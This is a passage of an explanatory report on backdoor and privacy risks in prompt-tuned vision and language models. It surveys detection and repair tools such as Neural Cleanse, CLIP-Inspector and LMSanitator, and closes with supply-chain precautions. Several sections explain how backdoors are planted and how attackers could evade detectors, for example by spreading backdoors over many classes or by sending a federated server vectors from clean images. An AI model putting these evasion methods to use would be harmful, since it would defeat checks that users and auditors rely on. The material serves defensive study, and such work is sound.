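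Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, a private training method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In practice, the training procedure caps each example's influence on an update and adds random noise.

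Wang and colleagues trained soft prompts for Llama2-7b with and without this protection, using ε = 8.

| Task | No prompt | Ordinary soft prompt | Private soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 78.67% | 94.84% | 90.60% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 44.50% | 72.03% | 62.40% |
| News topics | 76.57% | 93.47% | 83.73% |
| Opinions in short phrases | 53.11% | 92.36% | 85.95% |

Making the prompts private lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, but every private prompt did better than no prompt. The formal guarantee is weak at this setting because one record could make a result up to e⁸, or about 2,981, times as likely. Even so, measured leakage on film reviews fell from 56.1% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing.

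Training a prompt on a company's hosted model normally means sending the company the data. Wang and colleagues' method, POST, avoids this. The company gives the user a small compressed model, the user trains a private prompt on it, and the company adapts that prompt to the large model with public text. Accuracy on film reviews was 87.50% or 89.91%, depending on the public text. The choice of public text made a larger difference on short phrases, where accuracy was 68.88% or 80.17%.

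Wu and colleagues found it hard to keep visual prompts useful under differentially private training, even at ε = 20, and suspect that their training sets were too small. They had more success adding noise to the prompt after training. On CIFAR-10, a moderate amount of noise reduced membership inference almost to random guessing and left the prompt with 41.40% accuracy. A little more noise reduced accuracy to 29.70%.

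Adding noise to the provider's prompt did not hide the size of the training set from an attacker who added the same noise to their shadow prompts, even when the noise made that prompt useless. Differential privacy isn't designed to hide facts about a whole dataset, such as its size or the share of men in it, because removing one person from a large dataset barely changes them.

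## Can a user detect or remove a backdoor?

A user can detect or remove some backdoors, but no published method works on every kind. Older tools mostly failed against BadBone and Poison-then-Hide. CLIP-Inspector, a detector designed for prompt-tuned CLIP models, classified 47 of 50 models correctly and also detected the CLIP models backdoored with Poison-then-Hide. LMSanitator found most task-agnostic backdoors in language models. Most of these methods require the model's weights, and few have been tested against an attacker who knew about them.

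### Searching for the trigger

A user who suspects that a model has a backdoor can try to reconstruct the unknown trigger, a technique called trigger inversion. Making a clean model classify every image as "automobile" usually takes a large change to the images, but a small patch may be enough if the model is backdoored.

Neural Cleanse searches for such a patch for each class t in turn. It minimises

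average of ℓ(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·‖m‖

Here p is a pattern of pixels and the mask m sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel of the image x. The first term makes the model assign every image to class t, and the second keeps the mask small. The tester then checks whether any class needs an unusually small mask:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.48 × median distance from the median)

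Suppose a model has ten classes. The median mask covers 69 pixels, the median distance from 69 is 5 pixels, and the mask for "automobile" covers 12 pixels. The index for "automobile" is (69 − 12)/(1.48 × 5), or 7.7, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

Another detector, ABS, stimulates a model's internal neurons to different degrees while the model processes a few clean images. It then picks out suspicious neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger for each.

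### Learning from models with known backdoors

MNTD doesn't assume what a trigger looks like. The tester trains many clean models and many backdoored ones with varied triggers, then trains a classifier, called a meta-classifier, to distinguish the two groups and applies it to the suspect model. The method takes a lot of compute, since the tester may have to train hundreds of models, and it may fail if the suspect model differs too much from them.

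### Pruning and distillation

Pruning switches off parts of the network. Fine-Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses parts that are inactive on ordinary images, so it measures the activity of each channel (a group of related values within a layer) and removes the least active ones.

Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate the internal activity of a "teacher" model. NAD makes the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean data. MIMIC normally uses a separate encoder known to be clean.

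| Method | Purpose | Access needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Weights | Clean images |
| ABS | Detection | Weights | A few clean images |
| MNTD | Detection | Ability to run the model | Enough to train many other models |
| Fine-Pruning | Removal | Weights | Clean images, without labels |
| NAD | Removal | Weights | Clean images with labels |
| MIMIC | Removal | Weights and a teacher encoder | Clean images, without labels |

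A user who downloaded the backbone has its weights. One who reaches it only through an online service cannot use most of these methods.

### The six defences tried on BadBone

Yang and colleagues tested three detectors on six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, with one targeted and one untargeted attack for each of three backbones. For MNTD, they trained 200 clean models, 200 backdoored models and 50 meta-classifiers.

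| Backbone | Attack | Neural Cleanse index | Share of MNTD's meta-classifiers that flagged the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Targeted | 1.13 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | Targeted | 1.37 | 2% |
| BiT-M | Targeted | 1.03 | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 1.28 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 1.37 | 40% |
| BiT-M | Untargeted | 1.45 | 100% |

Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in any of the six models, and neither did ABS, which used 50 CIFAR-10 images. Neural Cleanse's failure on the untargeted attacks is unsurprising, because their trigger shifts each class to the next one instead of sending every image to a single class. Its failure on the targeted attacks is more informative, because their trigger is a small white square, the kind it is designed to detect.

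A majority vote among MNTD's meta-classifiers would catch both BiT-M models and miss the other four. But Yang and colleagues report no MNTD results for clean prompted models. The meta-classifiers might have flagged a clean BiT-M model too, because its pre-training differs from that of the other two backbones.

The other three defences try to remove the backdoor, and the researchers applied them to the backbone without its prompt. They ran NAD with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Against the targeted attack on ResNet-50, NAD left the attack success rate almost unchanged (98.66% before, 99.10% after) and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.04% to 81.72%. Against the untargeted attack, it reduced the share of wrong answers on triggered images only from 94.88% to 86.72%.

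Yang and colleagues tested two removal methods, D-BR and the pruning method CLP, only on ResNet-18 with the targeted attack. D-BR failed to stop the attack and left the model with 13.94% accuracy, not much better than guessing. CLP stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.52% to 52.10%, so the researchers counted it as a failure too.

That judgement is too harsh, because a clean ResNet-18 with a prompt has 54.10% accuracy on the same task. About 23 of the 25 percentage points that CLP removed came from the attacker's training on CIFAR-10, so the user ended up with roughly the accuracy that a clean backbone would have given.

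This is only one result on one backbone. The paper doesn't report ImageNet accuracy after CLP, so the pruned backbone might do worse on other tasks. The model's starting accuracy of 77.52% differs from the 85.88% listed for the targeted ResNet-18 in the NAD test, so the two tests probably used separately trained copies.

### Does dormancy explain the failures?

Yang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the backdoor's dormancy. Dormancy cannot explain why Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD failed, because they examined the model with its prompt in place. Neural Cleanse and ABS also search for the trigger themselves.

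Neural Cleanse may have failed to flag the backdoor because of how it compares classes. Jindal and colleagues note that trigger inversion often finds adversarial noise instead of a planted trigger. If such noise works for several classes, the planted trigger may not stand out. Comparing the mask found for "automobile" with the real white square would show whether the search missed the trigger or found it but did not rank it as unusual.

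A more plausible explanation for NAD's failure is that the backdoor is dormant without a prompt. NAD trained on ImageNet images with no prompt border, which probably changed little about how the backbone handles bordered CIFAR-10 photographs. But CLP, which also modified only the backbone, stopped the attack, so tools that examine only the weights can sometimes stop a backdoor that needs a prompt.

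As future work, Yang and colleagues suggest testing the prompt and the trigger separately and comparing a backbone's behaviour across different prompts and tasks.

### How CLIP-Inspector works

Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for a company that sends its data to a provider and receives a prompt-tuned CLIP model. An independent auditor checks the model before the company uses it. The auditor needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled photographs that belong to none of those classes. The company doesn't have to share its data with the auditor.

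Older detectors are poorly suited to backdoored prompts. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, but BadCLIP's trigger is faint noise over the whole image. Methods that inspect CLIP's encoders find nothing because the attacker hasn't changed the encoders.

The audit has five steps:

1. For a candidate class c, the auditor starts with random noise δ that changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.
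2. The auditor adjusts the noise to minimise the margin objective:

   L(δ) = −average of [l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ)], with the maximum over all k ≠ c

   Here l_k is the similarity between the image and the description of class k. The bracket is the lead of class c over its strongest rival, so minimising L makes that lead as large as possible. The search takes only about 32 adjustments.
3. The auditor adds the finished noise to other photographs and measures how many the model assigns to c.
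4. After repeating this for every class, the auditor calculates

   S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

Each z is the number of standard deviations between the class and the average class. A backdoored class should have a high success rate and a low loss, and both raise its score.
5. The auditor standardises the scores in the same way and declares the model backdoored if the highest standardised score is at least 2. The class with that score is the suspected target.

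The margin objective produces better triggers than simpler alternatives. Noise found with it made models with BadCLIP's backdoor assign 91.09% of photographs to the attacker's class, compared with 77.66% when the objective was only to maximise the class's similarity and 81.45% when it was to minimise the ordinary classification error.

Checking 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100 graphics processor, compared with six hours for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. Using 500 photographs instead of 1,000 reduced the reconstructed triggers' success by 5–10%, and using 100 reduced it by 50–60%.

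### How much does a CLIP-Inspector verdict tell a user?

The test covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. Its accuracy was 94%, but a detector that called every model backdoored would have scored 80%.

A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold gives a clearer comparison. CLIP-Inspector gave a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 97.3% of the time. Neural Cleanse did so 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

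Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and that rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and the error rates match those in the test. The auditor would flag nine or ten of the backdoored models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A positive result therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

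Whether a class can reach the threshold also depends on the number of classes. With n classes, the highest possible standardised score is √(n − 1). A score of 2 is impossible with fewer than five classes, so a model that only distinguishes "tumour" from "no tumour" would always pass. Since CLIP accepts any class name, an auditor could add unrelated classes to the list, but the published test had no task this small.

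The more classes a model has, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm by chance. If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. The single false alarm suggests that real scores exceed 2 less often than this. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a few models already known to be clean or backdoored.

All three errors occurred on datasets where the classes are hard to tell apart: aircraft models, textures and satellite images. The researchers reply that nobody would bother to backdoor a model that performs poorly, but a weak model can still be the best one available for a difficult task.

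CLIP-Inspector also correctly identified backdoors that the researchers had planted in CLIP's image encoder by full fine-tuning, using three different triggers. It may therefore help people who download a whole backbone as well as those who receive a prompt.

### Repairing the model

The auditor can also use the reconstructed noise to repair the model. They add it to clean images from the company's task, keep the correct labels and briefly retrain the network that generates the prompt. This teaches the model to ignore the noise and, if the reconstruction is good enough, the attacker's real trigger.

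Averaged over five attacks and ten datasets, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 84.37% to 6.10%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 80.61% before and 80.82% after.

Unlike detection, the repair needs labelled images from the task. A company that has these images could train a new prompt instead. Jindal and colleagues don't compare the two options. Repair is more useful when the backdoor is in the encoder, because a new prompt may leave it active.

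### What happened with Poison-then-Hide?

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack. On ResNet-50 models, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five published backbones. It flagged one of the five that the victim had fine-tuned, but did not rank the real target among the five most suspicious classes. DECREE, which searches for a small patch that makes an encoder give all images nearly the same features, flagged none of them.

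The removal methods often seemed to work at first. The table shows attack success rates on aerial photographs immediately after each defence and after more training on clean data. Without a defence, the rate after the victim's fine-tuning was 87.05%.

| Defence | Model treated | After the defence | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Published backbone | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-Pruning | Victim's fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% |
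| MIMIC, clean teacher | Published backbone | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, clean teacher | Victim's fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned teacher | Published backbone | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, pruned teacher | Victim's fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% |

The first result means little, because the trigger hardly worked on the published backbone anyway. Pruning the victim's fine-tuned model did weaken the backdoor, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.87% to 61.69%. Further training restored the accuracy, but it also restored much of the backdoor.

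MIMIC worked best with a teacher known to be clean, but a user who has a clean encoder could use it instead of the suspect one. When the teacher was a pruned copy of the suspect model, the backdoor came back more strongly.

Someone who only trains prompts wouldn't fine-tune the repaired backbone, so the backdoor might not return. Jin and colleagues didn't test this.

Two newer defences also failed. MARTINI reconstructs triggers and retrains the model on them with correct labels. The attack success rate was still 99.85% after this retraining and 81.50% after clean fine-tuning. DeDe filters out suspicious images before the model classifies them, but on ResNet-50 it rejected 79% of the clean images. Of the triggered images it let through, the model still classified 95.56% as the target class.

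CLIP-Inspector did much better, flagging all five CLIP models. After repair, the attack success rate was 2.15% and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.07%. The trigger had almost no effect left, since about 2.2% of images would belong to the target class anyway if the 45 classes were equally common.

In this test, the victims had fine-tuned all of CLIP. The repaired models' accuracy almost matches that of the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that CLIP-Inspector examined the models after the backdoor had become active. CLIP-Inspector might not detect the backdoor in the published backbone, where the attacker has suppressed it. Jin and colleagues also report no comparison with clean CLIP models and no further training after the repair.

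### LMSanitator for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text because a word can't be changed gradually. Wei and colleagues' defence, LMSanitator, instead searches for the fixed output vector that a task-agnostic backdoor makes the model produce when the trigger is present.

The user needs the model's weights and some clean sentences, 2,000 in the experiments. The search inserts trainable vectors at random positions in the sentences and adjusts them to meet three goals:

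- The model's output should move far from its normal output for the same sentence.
- Different sentences should produce similar outputs.
- The output should differ from any suspicious vectors that the search has already found.

LMSanitator repeats the search from different starting points. It then discards results that depend on inserted values outside the range of real word vectors, or that leave the outputs for different sentences too varied. If any suspicious output remains, it reports a backdoor.

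The user can then reject the model or keep it and monitor its outputs. The monitor compares the signs of the numbers in each output with those in the suspicious vectors, and raises an alarm if more than about 80% match. For a model with 768 output numbers, that means at least 615 matches. If signs matched at random, there would be 384 matches on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a chance alarm would be extremely unlikely. Real outputs aren't random, but Wei and colleagues found that the monitor rarely flagged clean text.

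When LMSanitator raises an alarm, it deletes words from the text, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears. The model can then classify the remaining text correctly instead of rejecting it.

On 960 models, half of them backdoored, the detector was right 92.8% of the time. In a separate test, it found 239 of the 252 backdoors planted in 42 models. Monitoring reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in most cases. However, the monitor cannot recognise a vector that the search didn't find, as with the 13 missed backdoors.

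Prompt learning helps LMSanitator because the frozen backbone keeps the output for triggered text close to the vector that the defence found. Full fine-tuning could make the monitor less reliable. LMSanitator isn't designed for backdoors that target one class of a particular task, such as those in poisoned soft prompts.

### Does DePLe add anything to a new prompt?

DePLe, the defence by Khan and colleagues, uses a small set of clean labelled images to train a new prompt p in place of the suspect prompt p′. It minimises

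L = average of ℓ(F(x; p), y) − average of ‖T(p, cᵢ) − T(p′, cᵢ)‖²

T is the text encoder's output, scaled to length 1, and cᵢ is the name of class i. The first term trains the new prompt to be accurate, and the second trains it to produce class descriptions that differ from the suspect prompt's.

The researchers tested DePLe on all twelve combinations of model and dataset that they had attacked with BAPLe. They also tried simple image filters, which need no training or labelled data. The table shows some of the results, including those for JPEG compression. Lower backdoor accuracy is better.

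| Model and dataset | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | With JPEG compression | With DePLe | Ordinary accuracy, before and after DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 0.996 | 0.551 | 0.051 | 0.813, 0.833 |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID X-rays | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.544 | 0.841, 0.834 |
| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 0.999 | 0.794 | 0.308 | 0.636, 0.577 |
| PLIP, bowel tissue | 0.982 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.878, 0.943 |
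| QuiltNet, bowel tissue | 0.955 | 0.453 | 0.666 | 0.893, 0.962 |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 0.820 | 0.602 | 0.664 | 0.903, 0.905 |

DePLe reduced backdoor accuracy in all twelve cases and beat every filter in nine. But on QuiltNet, JPEG compression did better than DePLe on two of the three datasets. Compression can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. It lowered QuiltNet's accuracy on bowel tissue from 0.893 to 0.775.

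With DePLe, QuiltNet misclassified fewer than 4% of ordinary bowel tissue images, so such errors can explain only a small part of the 66.6% backdoor accuracy. The trigger must still be causing the clean encoder to misclassify images, even though the attacker never touched the new prompt.

Training an ordinary new prompt needs the same kind of data as DePLe. When Khan and colleagues removed DePLe's second term and trained the prompt for accuracy alone, the improvement in ordinary accuracy on some datasets disappeared. The second term may therefore improve accuracy, but without a backdoor accuracy for that version, the experiment doesn't show whether it also improves security. Testing the old trigger on an ordinary new prompt would settle the question.

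### Filtering participants in joint training

When several organisations train a prompt together, the server can try to leave out dishonest participants. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, proposed a filter that looks for signs of a trigger in the vectors that CLIP calculates for images. It works as follows:

1. Before joint training starts, the server adds triggers to some images from Caltech101 and trains a detector to distinguish their vectors from those of clean images.
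2. In each round, the participants send the server their prompts and the vectors for their images, but not the images themselves.
3. The detector counts the suspicious vectors from each participant.
4. The server excludes the participants with the highest counts and averages the remaining prompts. The number it excludes is the largest number of attackers it expects.

The table shows attack success rates under SABRE-FL and two existing defences in the main test, where a quarter of the participants were dishonest. The median method takes the middle value of each number across the participants' prompts instead of the average, and FLAME is another method for combining updates safely.

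| Dataset | No defence | Median | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 28.1% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft models | 93.9% | 79.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

SABRE-FL had the lowest rate on every dataset, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the undefended system's. It beat FLAME by less than four points on every dataset except aircraft.

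The method also reduces privacy, because participants must share a vector for each image, which ordinary joint prompt training doesn't require. The researchers argue that these vectors reveal less than raw images or gradients, but they acknowledge that techniques for extracting data are still developing. The server also relies on a guess at the number of attackers. If the guess is too low, some attackers remain, and if it is too high, the server excludes honest participants.

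### Which defences have faced an informed attacker?

Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD failed against BadBone even though its training objective contains nothing designed to evade them. An attacker who tailored a backdoor to these detectors would probably evade them at least as well.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker first trained BadCLIP as usual, then continued training with slightly altered copies of the trigger paired with correct labels. This taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that an approximate reconstruction would fail. The reconstructed triggers became about 20% less successful, but CLIP-Inspector still detected the backdoors reliably. The extra training also reduced the attack's own average success rate from 98.48% to 64.35%.

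An attacker could also evade the detector by planting backdoors for many classes, so that none stands out. If k of n classes have equally strong backdoors and the rest have none, the highest standardised score is √((n − k)/k). With 50 classes, ten backdoors give a score of exactly 2, and eleven give 1.88, which is below the threshold. An auditor could counter this by also checking the raw success rates, since the reconstructed noise usually works on only about 5% of photographs for a clean class. The main test did not cover this attack, because each backdoored model had a single target class.

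Wei and colleagues report that LMSanitator withstood attackers who adapted to it, but Khan and colleagues left testing DePLe against such attackers to future work. An attacker who expected DePLe could train the trigger to work with many different prompts, and the QuiltNet results suggest that some triggers already do.

SABRE-FL has a more basic weakness, because it relies on attackers to send accurate vectors. A participant could train its prompt on triggered images but send the server vectors from clean ones. The detector would then not flag the participant, and the poisoned prompt would enter the average. To prevent this, the server would need to verify that the vectors came from the images used in training.

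## What precautions can an organisation take?

An organisation can block several attacks by downloading the pre-trained model from its original developer, checking the developer's signature and training its own prompt. These steps don't show that the original weights are harmless. Comparing the model with an independent copy and testing it with the prompt in place can reveal some backdoors. Most precautions specific to prompt learning are still inferred from how the attacks work.

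Suppose a hospital wants to sort photographs of skin into seven conditions. It has too few labelled photographs to train a network from scratch, so it plans to download a ResNet-50 backbone and train a border of pixels as a prompt. An attacker might want the resulting classifier to label as harmless every photograph that carries a certain mark.

### Choosing a source and a file format

The hospital should get the weights from the original developer, not from someone who has repackaged them. This is easy for ResNet-50, which the hospital could get from Torchvision, the PyTorch project's image library, as Yang and colleagues did for their clean copy. This precaution protects against an attacker who publishes an altered copy, but not against a dishonest developer or an intruder who has changed the developer's files.

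The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of security risks, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that model cards don't guarantee a model's origin. Even a convincing description may come from an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account or created a similar one.

The hospital should also choose a file format that stores only weights, such as safetensors, because opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries recommend such formats in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, and say the formats rarely have significant downsides. The agencies add that attackers can hide code in installation or preprocessing scripts. ResNet-50 has a standard design, so the hospital can load the weights with PyTorch's own code and ignore any scripts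 that come with them.

A safe file format doesn't limit what the weights can do. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes a malicious LoRA adapter for a language model with half a billion weights. Training the adapter took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card and produced a file of about 35 MB. A safetensors file can carry such an adapter without containing any malicious code.

### What a signature proves

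After downloading the file, the hospital can calculate its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. If the two differ, the file has changed. A match is less informative if the hash came from the same page as the file, because anyone who could replace one could probably replace the other.

A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires the publisher's private key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

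1. The developer calculates a hash for each of the model's files, including the weights and settings, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a private key and publishes the signature alongside the model.
3. The hospital checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the key belongs to the developer it expects.
4. The hospital recalculates the hashes of its own files and compares them with the list.

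If every check succeeds, the hospital knows that someone with the developer's key signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The weights could still contain a backdoor, because a BadBone attacker could sign a poisoned backbone with their own key, and the signature would be valid.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. A developer can reduce that risk by signing the model at both points. The hospital should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it, in case someone has altered the stored copy.

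Confirming the signer's identity is essential because anyone can create a key and sign a file. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users of Granite models to check for a particular IBM identity. This check fails if an attacker has stolen the developer's key.

A signature covers only the files the developer signed. Quantising a model or converting it to another format changes the hashes, so the original signature no longer matches. An organisation that needs a different format can verify the original and convert it itself.

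Some suppliers already sign their models. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue. HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it. If a model is unsigned, the hospital can at least compare hashes obtained through separate channels.

### Keeping records of origin

The eight agencies advise organisations to require an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's models, data and other components. The hospital's inventory should include the backbone's source and version, the data used to train the prompt, and the prompt itself. If someone later finds a backdoor in the backbone, the hospital can quickly identify every product that uses that backbone.

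Records of a model's history can be wrong or falsified. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document this history without cryptographic verification. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks evidence about a model's training and release before admitting the model to a trusted system.

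Signing a record shows who made each claim, but the claim can still be false. Under CoSAI's approach, customers stop trusting publishers who make false claims. This is a weak deterrent against backdoors, because few customers are likely to discover one.

### Comparing the backbone with an independent copy

If a supplier describes its file as an ordinary ResNet-50, the weights should match those of the same version from the original developer. The hospital can load both copies and compare the weights, even if the file formats differ. BadBone changes the weights, so this comparison would expose the substitution. It would miss a backdoor that was already in the developer's version, because both copies would contain it.

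If the supplier says it has improved the model, the weights will differ and the hospital can compare only behaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting BadBone's effect on ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy (72.03% instead of 76.15%) at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need approximately this many test images for each model:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.7615 × 0.2385 + 0.7203 × 0.2797) / 0.0412² ≈ 1,770

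The calculation assumes separate images for the two models. Testing both on the same images would normally require fewer.

The hospital should also train a border on each backbone and compare accuracy on its own photographs. If the supplier's backbone does far better, the hospital should ask which data the supplier trained it on. A small difference doesn't rule out an attack, as BadBone's STL-10 experiment showed.

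### Training the prompt and choosing the label mapping

The hospital can avoid poisoned prompts by training its own border on photographs it has checked, but this does not protect it from backdoors in the backbone, such as BadBone. It should keep the finished border private, because the border can reveal facts about the patients' photographs.

A hospital without the necessary staff could pay a provider to train the prompt and an independent auditor to inspect the result. CLIP-Inspector suits this arrangement only if the hospital uses CLIP instead of ResNet-50. Jindal and colleagues recommend that a person review any model CLIP-Inspector flags.

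With ResNet-50, the hospital should also choose its own label mapping, since BadBone relies on the victim using the one the attacker expects. If the hospital calculates the mapping from a poisoned backbone's predictions, it could end up with the attacker's mapping.

The hospital could instead calculate the mapping with a different developer's ImageNet classifier, which has the same 1,000 classes, and then use that mapping with the chosen backbone. This might reduce accuracy because the mapping wouldn't be fitted to that backbone. The trigger could also still cause some mistakes.

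### Testing the product before and after release

An organisation should test the pre-trained model both on its own and with the prompt added. Damage to the model's original abilities is easier to see without the prompt, but a dormant backdoor would become active once the prompt is added.

Ordinary accuracy tests are not enough. OWASP warns that someone can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. It recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, with a focus on the model's intended use. The hospital's testers could add stickers, rulers, ink marks and small squares to photographs and see whether the predictions shift towards one condition. They would find only triggers similar to the ones they tried, and would probably miss faint noise.

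The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved model versions and testing each new version before use. For a prompted model, each entry should cover the backbone, prompt and label mapping together, because the product's behaviour depends on all three. If 20 departments have prompts for the same backbone, changing one prompt requires one new round of tests, but changing the backbone requires 20 rounds and probably 20 new prompts, which reduces the savings from sharing it.

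The agencies advise monitoring the product's inputs and outputs for unusual patterns once it is running. A sudden rise in "harmless" results might reveal repeated use of a trigger, but a single triggered photograph would be hard to notice. The hospital also has to protect the images it uses for comparison, because the tests are no longer reliable if an attacker can alter them.

### Using more than one backbone

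The hospital should avoid relying on one backbone for every critical function, because a single backdoor could then affect them all. For its most important decisions, it could run two products built on different backbones and ask a doctor to review any photograph for which their results differ. This would catch a trigger that affects only one of them.

The two products would also disagree often without an attack. If each is 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on at least 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of photographs, which doctors would then have to review. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the number might be lower. The agencies also suggest comparing several models, but they acknowledge that the cost may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

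The two backbones need separate origins, because models derived from the same parent could contain the same backdoor. Even then, some adversarial inputs could fool both.

### Tested precautions and inferences

The evidence for the precautions specific to prompt learning is uneven:

| Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Train the prompt in-house | Partly tested. Fixed triggers made for a poisoned prompt had little effect with a clean one, but some trained triggers may still work |
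| Choose a different label mapping | Inference. Yang and colleagues concede that this may weaken BadBone, but tested only the expected mapping |
| Compare accuracy with an independent copy | Partly tested. The experiments show gaps in accuracy, but not how often an honest supplier's model would show similar ones |
| Test the prompted model | Tested. CLIP-Inspector did well on CLIP, while older detectors missed most of the BadBone models |
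| Repeat the tests when the backbone or prompt changes | Inference from the fact that BadBone's behaviour depends on both |
| Use different backbones for critical functions | Inference from the way a shared backdoor spreads |

### What official guidance says about prompts and adapters

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the eight-country guidance in October and updated it in March 2026. The guidance suggests questions for suppliers, such as how they ensure that nobody has maliciously modified a model. It also advises buyers to put security requirements in their contracts, which could include the right to audit the supplier and limits on its use of their data. Suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them.

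The guidance covers fine-tuning but not learned prompts or adapters. Its advice to prune, compress or fine-tune a model to disrupt malicious changes also fits prompt learning poorly, because prompt learning normally leaves the backbone unchanged. Pruning can also give false reassurance, as it did with Poison-then-Hide.

OWASP covers add-ons in more detail. Its 2025 entry identifies LoRA and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as sources of new supply-chain risks, and describes an attacker who infiltrates a supplier and tampers with an adapter. The entry doesn't name soft prompts, though researchers often include them in parameter-efficient fine-tuning. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. Its supply-chain category includes third-party models, training data, adapters and "model artifacts", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A learned prompt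 could reasonably count as a model artifact.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the terminology that the eight agencies use to classify attacks. NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. In January, NIST (2026) released a discussion draft on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, a category that should include the hospital's classifier.

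NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, records that the project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The change did not alter documents already published. NIST describes the controls as a starting point and doesn't require organisations to use them.

A hospital that follows the eight-country guidance to the letter could verify its backbone carefully but still overlook the 279 KB file that contains its border. So it should explicitly include learned prompts and adapters in its inventory, approval process and supplier contracts.
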